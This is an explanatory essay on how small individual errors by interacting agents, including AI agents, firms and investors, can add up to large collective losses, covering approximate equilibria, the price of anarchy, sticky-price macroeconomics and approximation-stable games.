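# Amplification of small per-agent errors in interacting AI systems

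## What a small error is and when it counts as amplified

When people, firms or computer programs act in the same setting, each one's result depends partly on what the others do. Interaction amplifies small errors when each agent chooses slightly worse than it could have and loses almost nothing by it, but the group does far worse than it could have. Most of the tools for studying this come from game theory, the mathematics of such interdependent choices. In 1980, the economist Roy Radner introduced a notion of approximate equilibrium for players who do well but not perfectly, and computer scientists later worked out how much damage such players can do in networks and markets. The subject now applies to AI agents that trade or run errands alongside one another. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that errors tolerable in a single system could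 compound across a network of agents, and point out that developers still test AI systems in isolation.

### A game for two agents

Two agents simultaneously choose between actions A and B. The game is symmetric, so one table gives either agent's payoffs.

| | Other agent plays A | Other agent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 1 | 0.0101 |
| Agent plays B | 0 | 0.01 |

A is the better action whatever the other agent does, so two agents that choose exactly will both play A and collect 2 between them. If both play B instead, each gets 0.01, but either could get 0.0101 by switching to A alone. An agent's *forgone payoff* is what it loses, by its own measure, by not choosing the best action. Here it is 0.0001 for each agent, about 1% of what it could have had, and 0.0002 for the two together. But the pair collects 0.02 instead of 2, a 99% loss of welfare. The *amplification factor* is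 the social loss caused by the agents' errors divided by the sum of their forgone payoffs. In this case it is 1.98 divided by 0.0002, or 9,900.

If both agents play B and one switches to A, it gains 0.0001 and its partner drops from 0.01 to 0. The partner can then gain 1 by switching too, which raises the first agent's payoff from 0.0101 to 1. So the pair loses a total of 1.98 because neither agent makes a first switch that would gain it 0.0001. When both play A, an agent that switches to B loses 1, which is too much to count as a small error. Small errors can therefore keep both agents playing B, but they cannot move the pair from A to B one agent at a time.

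The factor of 9,900 comes from an arbitrary choice of payoff for an agent that plays A against B. If that payoff is written as 0.01 × (1 + e), with e = 0.01 in the table, the factor is 99/e. It grows without limit as e approaches 0, although the social loss stays at 1.98. At e = 0 neither agent is making an error and the factor is undefined. A large factor can therefore come from a very small error as easily as from a large loss, so it means little unless the loss is reported with it.

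### Exact and approximate equilibrium

An agent's *best response* is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a state in which every agent plays a best response. The A/B game has exactly one, in which both agents choose A. An *ε-equilibrium* is a state in which no agent could gain more than ε by changing only its own action. "More than ε" can be read in more than one way.

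Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, use an amount. If π_i(s) is agent i's payoff in state s, and s′ is the same state except that agent i has switched to some other action, the additive condition is

π_i(s) ≥ π_i(s′) − ε, for every agent and every switch.

Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis (2008), in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, prefer to measure error as a fraction of cost rather than as a fixed amount. In their model, an agent stays where it is as long as its cost is at most 1 + ε times the cost of any alternative. They prefer a fraction because agents' costs can differ widely, so a single amount suits few of them, and because a theory whose results are ratios needs a definition that does not change with the units. For payoffs, the matching condition is that each agent gets at least 1 −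 ε times the payoff of its best alternative.

With both agents at B, the additive ε is 0.0001 and the multiplicative ε is just under 0.01. By contrast, *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) scales the error to the range of payoffs open to the agent given what the others are doing, so that the best available action has ε = 0 and the worst has ε = 1. An agent facing B can get 0.0101 or 0.01. It takes 0.01, so its ε is 1, the largest possible. Sourbut and colleagues want to grade an agent's skill, and an agent that picks the worse of two options has shown none, however small the difference in payoff. For amplification, the size of that difference matters, because a gain of 0.0001 gives neither the agent nor its owner much reason to correct the error. In what follows, "small" therefore means small as an amount or as a fraction of payoff, unless the text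 names another scale.

An observer who knows that every agent is within a modest ε of its own best choice may still know very little about the group's state, because many states can meet that condition. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* reports that laboratory players each earned $0.99 less on average than they would have with their best responses. With an ε of that size, offers of $5.00 and $0.05 are both compatible with approximate equilibrium.

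For agents that play repeatedly, the corresponding quantity is *regret*, which is how much better an agent would have done over time with the best single fixed action. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) studies sequences of play in which every agent's average regret shrinks towards zero. If the pair plays B a thousand times, each agent's total regret is 0.1, while the pair has lost 1,980. Regret is so much smaller than the loss because its calculation holds the other agent's past actions fixed, even though the partner, facing A, would very likely have moved to A as well.

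### Welfare and the price of anarchy

*Welfare* is the sum of all agents' payoffs, and *social cost* is the sum of all their costs. The *price of anarchy* is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. The *price of stability* uses the best equilibrium in place of the worst. For payoffs, the ratio is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare at equilibrium, so 1 still means no loss.

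In the A/B game, the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 1 at exact equilibrium, since the only equilibrium is also the best state. If states within 1% of equilibrium also count, and randomised play is left aside, the price of anarchy rises to 100 while the price of stability stays at 1. Christodoulou and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which a larger ε lets in more states and so can raise the price of anarchy or lower the price of stability, but never the reverse. How fast the price of anarchy rises with ε depends on the game. In the class of games that Roughgarden calls smooth, an inequality that holds in every state keeps the increase gradual.

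Much of this theory concerns *congestion games*, in which agents choose resources, such as roads, whose value to each user depends on how many use them. Sourbut and colleagues give an example with two self-driving cars. The autobahn is worth 6 to a car and the beachfront road 2, but if both cars take the same road, each car's payoff falls by 3 on the autobahn or by 2 on the beachfront road. Each car does better on the autobahn whichever road the other takes, so both take it and get 3 each, for a total of 6. If they split up, the total would be 8. Because this is the only equilibrium, the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 8/6, or about 1.33.

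If one of the cars takes the beachfront by mistake, it forgoes 1, the other car gains 3, and the pair reaches the best possible total. An error can help or harm the group, depending on whether the agent that errs gets out of the others' way or into it.

Adding a constant to every payoff also changes the price of anarchy but not the amplification factor. Adding 1 to every payoff in the A/B game leaves the agents' incentives unchanged, but the ratio of best welfare to welfare at B falls from 100 to about 2 because both totals rise. Each agent's fractional error shrinks from about 1% to about 0.01%. The amplification factor is still 9,900, since it compares one difference with another. A ratio such as the price of anarchy makes most sense where zero has a real meaning, as it does for travel time.

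### Four kinds of error

Agents can take the same slightly wrong action for different reasons, and the reason affects both what the group loses and what would correct the error.

An agent may know its payoffs and still settle for *a slightly worse action*, out of habit or because looking further isn't worth the trouble. Economists have long relied on this without always calling it an error. Even the smallest wheat trader could in principle raise the price slightly by holding back some wheat. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* points out that the standard theory of competitive markets assumes no trader bothers. In that case, the small error helps the market work well.

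*A misjudged payoff* is an error of belief. The agent picks the action that looks best, but its estimates are off. In *The Price of Uncertainty*, Balcan, Blum and Mansour describe jobs that choose among machines whose speeds they must measure with imperfect clocks, so each estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth. Mailath and colleagues connect such errors to worse actions with the result that any Nash equilibrium of a game with nearly the same payoffs is an ε-equilibrium of the true game. If no estimate is off by more than δ, the action that looks best falls short of the true best by at most 2δ. The shortfall can reach 2δ when the agent overrates the action it picks by δ and underrates the best one by δ. In the A/B game, a δ of 0.00005 is enough to make B a reasonable choice against B, because the agent can estimate the payoff of both actions at 0.01005.

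An agent's apparent error may be a preference. A commuter who seems to overrate a slow road, for example, may like the view. *Playing the Wrong Game* (2014) studies agents who minimise a cost that differs from the true one, and addresses the objection that we should add up the perceived costs rather than the true ones, since agents act on what they perceive. Its "biased price of anarchy" uses the true costs of the outcome that agents reach by acting on their perceived costs. This is right for mistakes but wrong for preferences, because a preference involves no error to count.

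An agent that takes *an occasional random action* can forgo the same average payoff as one with a steady small lapse, yet harm the group far less. Suppose each agent in the A/B game intends to play A but plays B once in 10,000 rounds. Playing B against A lowers the agent's payoff by 1, so its average forgone payoff is 0.0001 a round, the same as for an agent that always plays B with a partner who also always plays B. The pair's average loss is about 0.0004 a round, compared with 1.98 when both always play B, and the amplification factor is about 2 rather than 9,900.

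In a more refined model, errors are rarer when they lose more payoff. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced this model, quantal response equilibrium, in 1995. The odds of choosing one action over another are exp(λ × the difference in payoff), where a larger λ means less noise. With λ = 10, an agent facing A plays B about once in 22,000 choices, while an agent facing B chooses between the two actions nearly at random. Two such agents at B would reach A by chance almost at once and then stay there. This kind of noise helps the pair, so something systematic must be at work if they remain at B. Random errors may also cancel. In the voting experiments that *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* describes, individual choices were very noisy, but one person's excess voting gave others a reason to vote less, and total turnout stayed close to the prediction.

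The remaining kind, *a slightly wrong objective*, arises when an agent acts for someone else. Sourbut and colleagues separate it from lack of skill. A car may take the autobahn when its passenger prefers the beachfront, because its designers gave it the wrong goal, or it may take the wrong road because it cannot work out the best route. In the A/B game, an assistant's scoring might add a stray 0.0002 to B. Against B it scores B at 0.0102 and A at 0.0101, so B is its exact best response and it loses nothing by its own score. The person it acts for still loses 0.0001. Better information would correct an agent that misjudged the payoffs, but this one would still play B with perfect information. For such an agent, "its own measure" has to mean the measure of the person it serves, because otherwise the error would not be counted.

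### What counts as amplification

Plenty of groups do badly, and small errors are to blame in only some of them. A case has to pass three tests:

- Each agent's error is small by its own measure.
- Without the errors, the outcome would have been much better.
- The harm passes through interaction, meaning that it depends on how the agents' actions bear on one another.

The A/B game with both agents at B passes all of these tests. The *prisoner's dilemma*, the best-known example of individually sensible choices leading to collective failure, does not. In the version that Mailath and colleagues use, two players who cooperate get 2 each and two who defect get 0 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with −1. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it leaves the pair with 4 less in total than mutual cooperation would, even though neither player has made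 an error that could be amplified.

Small errors can also make cooperation possible in this game. If the players meet a known number of times, discount later payoffs slightly, and each cooperate until the other defects, the only profitable deviation is to defect in the last round, for a gain of 1 in that round. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 500 rounds before the last, that gain is worth less than 0.007 at the start, so two players who each ignore gains that small can cooperate to the end. Mailath and colleagues warn, though, that whether an error is small can depend on when it is valued. Valued in the last round, the same error is 1, and for any ε below 1 the players defect in every round.

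The test about outcomes requires knowing what exact agents would have done, and the best equilibrium can be a poor guide to that. Balcan and colleagues describe a market with one shared site worth 1 in total and a private site for each player, worth 1/2 to player 2, 1/3 to player 3, and so on. All players start at their private sites. Player 2 moves to the shared site and gets all of its value. Player 3 follows because half of the shared site is worth more than 1/3, then player 4 because a third of it is worth more than 1/4, and the rest move for the same reason. With players numbered up to 1,000, welfare falls from about 6.5 to 1, even though every move was an exact best response. If welfare fell in the same way among slightly careless agents, their carelessness would not be the cause. Balcan and colleagues avoid this problem by mainly studying games in which exact responses never do much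 damage, so that a collapse under slight misjudgement must come from the misjudgement.

A large fault at one firm does not count as an amplified small error. When the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code in 2012, its system sent out over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, and the firm eventually lost more than $460 million, according to the SEC (2013), the US securities regulator. The error was enormous for Knight itself, so amplification is not needed to explain why it was costly.

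The test about interaction rules out something that engineers also call error amplification. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) defines an amplification factor for teams of AI agents as the team's probability of failure divided by that of a single agent. If ten agents work separately, each fails 1% of the time and any one failure spoils the result, the team fails 9.6% of the time and the factor is 9.6. The team fails more often because it has more agents that can fail, not because one agent's actions change what another ought to do, and an agent's failure need not be a small error. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports figures under the same name, 17.2 for language-model agents working independently and 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator. Those figures measure how mistakes multiply in the record of a team's work, so they can't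 be compared with the 9,900 of the A/B game, which compares payoffs.

A deliberate attacker also falls outside the definition, because it is not making an error. Balcan and colleagues treat such agents separately, as Byzantine players, and show that in some games a single one can lead all the others from a good equilibrium to a state whose cost grows in proportion to their number. The two cases do overlap mathematically. If one agent's presence can change another's costs by a factor of at most α, and an extra agent never raises the total cost of the rest, then misjudgements by a factor of √α can reproduce everything a single attacker could do. In games where agents split the cost of what they share, a newcomer can at most halve what another agent pays, so α is 2 and the misjudgements have to reach about 41%, which is too large to count as a small error.

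## Small private losses and large losses to others

In the A/B game, an agent loses little by making an error because the payoffs happen to be nearly equal. A more general reason applies when an agent can vary its action by degrees, as a firm varies its price or an investor the size of a holding. The agent's payoff curve is flat at its best action, because if the curve sloped there, the agent could do better by moving in one direction. A small error therefore makes almost no difference to its own payoff. The other agents' payoff curves usually do slope at that point, so the same error can lower their payoffs far more.

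### How the losses grow with the error

Suppose an agent's best action is x* and it takes x* + d instead. For small d,

loss to the agent ≈ c × d²/2

loss to the others ≈ g × d

where c measures how sharply the agent's payoff curve bends at the peak, and g is what the others lose in total for each unit by which the agent raises its action. The first line has no term in d because the slope of the agent's own payoff is zero at x*. Halving the error cuts the agent's loss to a quarter but the others' loss only to a half. Economists call a loss that shrinks with d² second-order and one that shrinks with d first-order. The amplification factor is the sum of both losses divided by the agent's own, which comes to 1 + 2g/(cd).

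For example, suppose each of many agents chooses a number x and loses (x − 1)²/2. Each also loses the average amount by which the others' numbers exceed 1. An agent cannot influence this second loss, so its best response is x = 1 whatever the others do. If everyone chooses 1 + d, each agent loses d²/2 through its own error and d through the errors of the others.

| Error d | Forgone payoff per agent | Total loss per agent | Amplification factor |
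|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.01005 | 201 |

The factor grows as the error shrinks, although the total harm falls, so here too it means little without the loss beside it.

The harm shrinks with d, so a flat peak alone cannot turn tiny errors into a collapse. That takes a very large g, or agents that react to one another. Suppose each agent's best choice rises by 0.9 for every unit of average excess among the others, and its own loss is half the square of its distance from that best choice. If the others are at 1.1, its best choice is 1.09, and with an error of 0.1 it picks 1.19. The others react by choosing higher numbers too, until the excess settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Each agent is still only 0.1 above its best response and still forgoes only 0.005, but it now loses 1 because of the others' excess, and the factor is 201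 instead of 21. If each agent's best choice fell by 0.9 instead, the reactions would reduce the excess, which would settle at about 0.05.

### What the argument assumes

This effect requires smooth payoffs. If the loss from an agent's own error in the first example were the distance between x and 1, an error of d would cause it a loss of d, the others' errors would add another d, and the factor would be 2 at every size of error. In some markets, a small error causes the agent an even larger loss. When two shops sell an identical product and customers always buy from the cheaper one, a shop that charges 1% more than its rival loses all of its sales, so it has a strong incentive to notice the error.

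The starting point must also fall short of the best state for the group. In the example, the group does best when everyone chooses 0. Each agent loses 1/2 by missing its favourite number but gains 1 because the others choose 0. Exact best responses therefore leave each agent 1/2 worse off than it would be if everyone chose 0, and errors of 0.1 add another 0.105. Suppose a government taxes each unit of x at a rate of 1 and returns the revenue in equal shares. Each agent's best choice becomes 0. If one agent chooses d instead, the others lose d from its choice and get d back in tax revenue, so g is zero. The agent loses d²/2, the group loses the same, and the factor is 1. The first-order effect always vanishes at a social optimum, because total welfare is at a peak there and therefore flat.

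Finally, the errors must, on average, be in the direction that harms others. If everyone in the untaxed example chose 0.9, each agent would lose 0.005 from its own error and gain 0.1 from the others' errors. *Consensus and Disagreement* (2023) contains a similar case. Its agents form opinions by combining their own initial opinions with what they hear, with some noise, from others. At any equilibrium, the group would gain if any one agent gave slightly more weight to its own initial opinion. An agent that gives that opinion slightly more weight than is best for itself therefore incurs a second-order loss and gives the others a first-order benefit.

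In most groups, agents will err in both directions. Suppose their errors have mean b and standard deviation σ. The average forgone payoff is then (b² + σ²)/2, but the average loss through others is only b, because the scatter cancels out. The amplification therefore depends on how much of the typical error is a bias shared across the group. With b = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the two losses together are about 3 times the forgone payoff. They would be 201 times the forgone payoff if every agent erred by exactly 0.01.

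### Errors that are correlated

Errors that average zero over the years can still lean the same way on a particular day. Suppose each of n agents makes an error with variance σ², and any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/n, which approaches 0 as n grows. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many agents there are. The table is for 100 agents, each with a standard deviation of 0.1.

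| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the average error | The same with unlimited agents | Independent agents that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between agents' errors, which an observer could easily miss in a small sample, means that 100 agents cancel one another's errors only about as well as nine independent agents would. Researchers have found correlated errors among language models too, including models from different companies.

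In the first example, swings in the average error do no lasting damage, because the gains on days when it leans down offset the losses on days when it leans up. They do lasting damage if the loss through others is curved. A group can then amplify its errors a great deal even if it starts at its social optimum, where there is no first-order effect. Suppose x = 1 is best for everyone, and each agent loses half the square of its own error plus 25 times the square of the average error of 100 others. With σ = 0.1, each agent loses 0.005 on average from its own error. It loses another 0.0025 through the others if their errors are independent, 0.027 if ρ is 0.1, and 0.25 if ρ is 1. The total loss is therefore 1.5, about 6.5, or 51 times the private loss. These ratios do not depend on the size of the errors, because doubling σ quadruples both losses.

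### Firms that leave their prices alone

Economists first worked out the argument in detail to explain recessions. If the amount of money in an economy falls by 5%, firms could in principle cut all prices and wages by 5% and keep producing as before. *A Near-Rational Model of the Business Cycle, with Wage and Price Inertia* (1985), by George Akerlof and Janet Yellen, describes an economy in which some firms keep their prices and wages unchanged after a change in the money supply, while the rest set theirs optimally. Akerlof and Yellen call the inert firms near-rational because each loses only a second-order amount of profit. Output and employment nevertheless change by a first-order amount. The firms' errors are in the same direction even if the firms have no contact with one another, because the same change in the money supply makes all of their old prices too high or all of them too low.

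Mankiw (1985), in *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles*, quantified the gap between private and social losses. A firm with a unit cost of 1 that sells 1/p² units at a price of p has an elasticity of demand of two, so a 1% higher price loses it about 2% of its sales. Its best price is 2, which earns a profit of 0.25. If demand across the economy falls by 1%, lowering all costs and the prices customers will pay in proportion, and the firm leaves its posted price alone, that price is now about 1% too high relative to everything else. The firm's real profit falls by 0.000025, a hundredth of 1%. The total surplus, which adds the customers' benefit from buying at that price to the firm's profit, falls by 0.005025, or 201 times as much, the same factor as in the first example at d = 0.01. The social loss is so much larger because the firm was already selling too little. Its customers value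 one more unit at 2 and it costs only 1 to make, so each further lost sale wastes about 1.

For an elasticity of ten, Mankiw gets a ratio of 23. Firms with more elastic demand charge prices closer to cost, so a lost sale wastes less, and they lose more profit from a wrong price. Mankiw's firms leave the price alone because changing it has a real cost, such as printing a new menu or catalogue, that exceeds the profit they would recover, so they are not making an error. The arithmetic is the same for a firm that leaves its price alone through inattention, but only the inattentive firm is making an error that interaction could amplify.

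Ball and Romer (1987), in *Are Prices Too Sticky?*, object that demand rises as well as falls. When demand rises by 1%, the firm's price is about 1% too low. The firm again loses 0.000025, but the total surplus rises by 0.004975 because the firm sells more. Averaged over one rise and one fall, the surplus is 0.000025 lower than with exact pricing. This equals the firm's own loss, so the factor drops from 201 to 1. The first-order argument explains why a recession may be harmful, but it gives no reason to think that sticky prices make people worse off on average.

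Ball and Romer find a different reason. When prices do not adjust, total spending in the economy fluctuates more, and this hurts everyone. In their model, each of many farmers makes a different product and buys the products of the others. Both the private and the wider harm are second-order, since both grow with the variance of the money supply, so everything depends on their relative size. If η is the elasticity of demand for one farmer's product, and γ measures how quickly extra work becomes more burdensome, the ratio of social to private loss is

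(1 + η(γ − 1))² / (η(η − 1)(γ − 1)²).

A subsidy can raise output to the socially best level, which removes the first-order effect of any single shock. The ratio then falls to 1 + 1/(η(γ − 1)).

| η | γ | Ratio without subsidy | Ratio with subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 72 | 6 |

Ball and Romer consider only the values in the top row plausible. An η of 2 already implies prices at twice the cost of production, and a γ of 1.1 implies that people would work far more hours for slightly better pay. They conclude that the harm to others can be arbitrarily large in principle, but that their simple model gives no reason to believe it is large in practice. They suggest that a model with a less perfect labour market might give a higher figure.

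The ratio is high when γ is close to 1 because a farmer then has almost no reason to change a price while everyone else's prices are stuck. In a companion paper, *Sticky Prices As Coordination Failure* (1987), Ball and Romer show that when a firm's desired price rises with other firms' prices, the firm gains more from adjusting its price if the others adjust theirs. The same economy can then have one equilibrium in which most prices are stuck and another, possibly much better for everyone, in which few are. Similarly, an agent that plays B by mistake in the A/B game loses little only if the other agent plays B too.

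Large swings in output can cause only small losses of welfare. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* extends Akerlof and Yellen's idea to competitive markets. If some firms hire and produce more whenever demand rises, a nearly optimal response, changes in demand move total output. Because an otherwise undistorted competitive economy starts from the best level of output, its output can change by a first-order amount while its welfare falls by only a second-order one.

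### Investors who share a mood

In a stock market, small shared errors can do harm even if they average out to zero, because investors learn from prices. A share price combines the knowledge of many people, so anyone who sees it rise has some reason to think others have had good news. But if the others were merely in a good mood, anyone who learns from the price picks up their error.

Hassan and Mertens (2017), in *The Social Cost of Near-Rational Investment*, model this effect in a whole economy. Households each hold different information about future productivity and make small, correlated errors in their expectations. These errors make share prices less informative, so investors face more uncertainty about returns, which distorts how much households save and how much capital the economy accumulates. Hassan and Mertens conclude that welfare can fall drastically even when the market appears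 efficient.

*Market Sentiment* (Hassan and Mertens, 2011) uses a simpler model to show how small the private losses can be. Investors divide their wealth between a safe asset and a risky one whose payout they don't know. Each has a private estimate of the payout, but the estimates are so noisy that about 100 investors would have to pool theirs to halve the variance. The market is large enough that this noise cancels out, and the price would reveal the payout exactly if investors made no shared errors. Hassan and Mertens then add a mood that makes everyone slightly too optimistic at some times and slightly too pessimistic at others. An investor can keep the mood out of a decision with a little mental effort.

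If that cost is 0.003% of consumption, or $1.50 for someone who spends $50,000 a year, investors will tolerate a mood with a standard deviation of about 1% of the payout's. The standard deviation of returns is then about 80% of the payout's. It would be zero if the price revealed everything and 100% if it revealed nothing, so even a mood this small destroys most of the information in the price.

The damage is so large because of feedback like that in the example where agents react to one another. If investors raise their estimates by *a* for each unit that the price rises, a shared error of 1 moves the price by 1 + *a* + *a*² + …, or 1/(1 − *a*). Investors rely heavily on the price because their private estimates are so poor. Solving the model's equations for these values gives an *a* of about 0.98, so the price moves nearly 50 times as far as the mood alone would move it. When information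 is even more dispersed, Hassan and Mertens find that a mental cost of around 0.001% of consumption can be enough to remove all information from the price.

This is a loss of information rather than a market crash, and it was calculated in a model, not measured in real markets. A slightly wrong portfolio costs its owner very little because of the flat peak. The harm to others comes from the variance of the mood, as in the curved example above, so Ball and Romer's point about shocks that go both ways does not remove it.

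### Whether agents would correct their errors

A second-order loss is hard for an agent to detect, so the agent may not learn to correct the mistake that causes it. Suppose each payoff in the first example has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. An agent comparing average payoffs needs about 3,200 trials each of x = 1.1 and x = 1 for the expected gap between the averages to reach two standard errors. For an error of 0.01, it needs about 32 million of each, because the difference in payoff is 100 times smaller and the number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the square of that difference.

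An agent that knows the rough shape of its payoff can do much better by trying values far from its current one. If it is at x = 1.1 and tries 0.1 and 2.1, the two results differ by 0.2 on average, and two trials of each are enough to show that it should lower x. Those four trials reduce its payoff by 2 in total, which takes 400 rounds to recover at 0.005 a round. Learning is therefore a serious objection when agents are patient and their surroundings stay the same, but a weak one when conditions change every few dozen rounds. Even perfect learning would only bring the agents back to x = 1, where each is still 1/2 worse off than at the social optimum.

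Nath and Stretcher (2005) object that Mankiw's firm compares the one-time cost of changing its price with the extra profit from a single period. A firm that also counted future profits might find the change worthwhile. In the first example, an agent whose error of 0.1 lasts forever loses 0.005 each period, which has a present value of 0.1 at an interest rate of 5%. The loss to others grows in the same proportion, so the factor doesn't change, but the agent has 20 times as much to gain from correcting the error.

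*Mistaking models for reality* (2012) summarises the economist Stephen Williamson's objection that if sticky prices did so much harm, someone should have arbitraged the costs away (made a profit by closing the gap between prices). But in Mankiw's model, the firm would gain only 0.000025 by correcting its price. Nearly all of the remaining benefit would go to its customers, who would have to organise to pay the firm for it.

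The objection is stronger in a stock market, where anyone who recognizes that the shared mood is mistaken can trade against it. Hassan and Mertens reply that an investor gains very little by resisting the mood, and gains even less as more people give in to it. Shared errors make returns riskier, so investors bet less on any given estimate and lose less when it is slightly wrong. Hassan and Mertens call the result a tragedy of the commons.

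However, this reply relies on the model's assumption that the mental cost of avoiding errors is proportional to wealth, which looks weak. For a $10 billion fund, 0.003% of wealth is $300,000, and a fund that could avoid the errors for less than that would have good reason to do so. Whether such funds could restore the information in prices depends on how many there are and how much risk they will bear.

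The result also depends on investors sharing a mood. If each erred independently, the errors would cancel and the price would still reveal the payout. Errors that are even partly correlated don't cancel completely, and they can become correlated without any communication when people read the same news or follow the same rule of thumb. Agents running copies of the same software are an extreme case, because they all share any error built into the program.

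## Games in which near-equilibrium play stays close to equilibrium

The A/B game has only one equilibrium, yet two agents that each forgo just 0.0001 can end up as far from it as possible. In some other games this cannot happen, because agents that forgo little must be acting almost as they would at the exact equilibrium. Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues (2010) call such games approximation-stable in *On Nash-Equilibria of Approximation-Stable Games*. They study these games because an equilibrium is a poor guide to what players will do if slightly careless players can settle far from it.

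### Measuring the distance

The definition covers two players with n actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1. Players may choose at random, so a strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each action. The *variation distance* between two strategies q and q′ is

d(q, q′) = ½ Σ |q_i − q′_i|,

which is the amount of probability a player has to move between actions to turn q into q′. Playing heads 60% of the time instead of 50% is a distance of 0.1. Two strategies with no action in common are at a distance of 1, the maximum. The distance between two states of the game is the larger of the two players' distances.

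A game is *(ε, Δ)-approximation-stable* if it has a Nash equilibrium such that every ε-equilibrium lies within Δ of it. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can raise their payoff by more than the absolute amount ε by switching strategies. Every game meets the condition with Δ = 1, so it is only useful when Δ is small.

In the A/B game, near-equilibrium play can be far from equilibrium for any ε of 0.0001 or more, because both agents playing B is then an ε-equilibrium at distance 1 from the exact one. Below that threshold, the same game is very stable. If both agents play B with probability x, each could gain x(1 − 0.9999x) by always playing A. This gain rises to about 0.25 at x = ½ and falls only to 0.0001 at x = 1, so an ε of 0.00009 keeps x at about 0.00009 or less. Every game with finitely many actions and a single equilibrium is stable if the errors are small enough. In practice, stability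 depends on whether real agents' errors are below the game's threshold.

### Three stable games

In Awasthi and colleagues' simplest example, each player gets 1 from one action and 0 from the other, whatever the opponent does. A player who puts probability Δ on the worse action loses exactly Δ in expected payoff, so Δ = ε.

In *matching pennies*, each player shows heads or tails. One wins 1 if the coins match and the other wins 1 if they differ. At the only equilibrium, both play heads half the time. Suppose the matcher plays heads with probability ½ + Δ and the opponent plays tails with probability ½ + Δ′. By always playing tails, the opponent could gain Δ(1 − 2Δ′) and the matcher could gain Δ′(1 + 2Δ). As the opponent leans further towards tails, it has less left to gain but the matcher has more. The larger of the two gains is at its smallest when they are equal, at

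ε = Δ(1 + 2Δ)/(1 + 4Δ).

If either player is Δ = 0.1 away from an even split, at least one of them could gain 0.086 or more by changing strategy. For Δ = 0.01, the corresponding minimum is 0.0098. In both cases, Δ is only slightly larger than ε, the most that either player could gain.

Rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and ½ for a tie, is stable with Δ = 4ε for any ε up to 1/6. At ε = 1/6, 4ε equals 2/3, the farthest any strategy can be from equal thirds. The factor of 4 comes from adding the amounts the two players could gain by switching strategies. If one player is Δ away from equal thirds, the best reply to it earns at least ½ + Δ/2, and the best reply to the other player earns at least ½. Since actual payoffs always sum to 1, the two possible gains sum to at least Δ/2, so one of them is at least Δ/4.

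Δ cannot be smaller than ε if a player leaves some action unused at the equilibrium. Suppose that player moves probability ε to the unused action. Its best possible payoff stays the same because the opponent has not changed, and it falls short of that payoff only when it plays the new action, by at most 1 each time. It could therefore gain at most ε by changing strategy. The opponent still faces the old strategy with probability 1 − ε and is already playing a best response to it, so it too could gain at most ε. The new state is therefore an ε-equilibrium at distance ε. In games where players use every action, a weaker lower bound applies. Awasthi and colleagues note that any state within α of an equilibrium is a 3α-equilibrium, so Δ cannot be less than ε/3.

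### What stability does for welfare

The definition used by Awasthi and colleagues implies a bound on welfare, though they do not discuss it. Suppose both players are within Δ of the exact equilibrium. Returning one player to its equilibrium strategy moves at most Δ of probability between outcomes whose payoffs differ by at most 1, so it changes each player's expected payoff by at most Δ. Returning the other player changes it by at most Δ again, so each payoff is within 2Δ of its equilibrium value, and welfare, the sum of the two payoffs, is within 4Δ.

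If Δ is at most k times ε at every size of error, the amplification factor cannot exceed 4k. It is usually lower. Suppose each player gets ½ for choosing A and another ½ if the other player chooses A. If both choose B with probability x, each loses x/2 through its own error and another x/2 through the other's, so the factor is 2 however small the errors are. In the previous section, payoffs were flat at their peaks, so an error of d lost the agent only d²/2, and the distance from equilibrium was √(2ε). That distance shrinks much more slowly than ε, so the factor there could grow without limit.

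With n agents, the same argument shows only that each payoff is within nΔ of its equilibrium value. For 100 agents with Δ = 0.01, nΔ is 1, which is the whole payoff range from 0 to 1. The bound is this loose because it allows for one agent changing another's payoff by the full range. If no agent can change another's payoff by more than 1/n, each payoff stays within 2Δ of its equilibrium value.

### When instability helps

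Careless agents in an unstable game can also do far better than exact ones. In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 10 each, two defectors get 4 each, and a lone defector gets 14 while the other player gets 0. If the players know they will play T rounds, exact players defect in every round. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the first.

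If each player instead cooperates until the other defects, each gives up only the 4 it could gain by defecting in the last round, or 4/T per round on average. Cooperation throughout is therefore an ε-equilibrium in average payoff once T reaches 4/ε, which is 400 rounds for an ε of 0.01. Over those 400 rounds, each player gives up 4 but earns 2,400 more than it would under constant defection.

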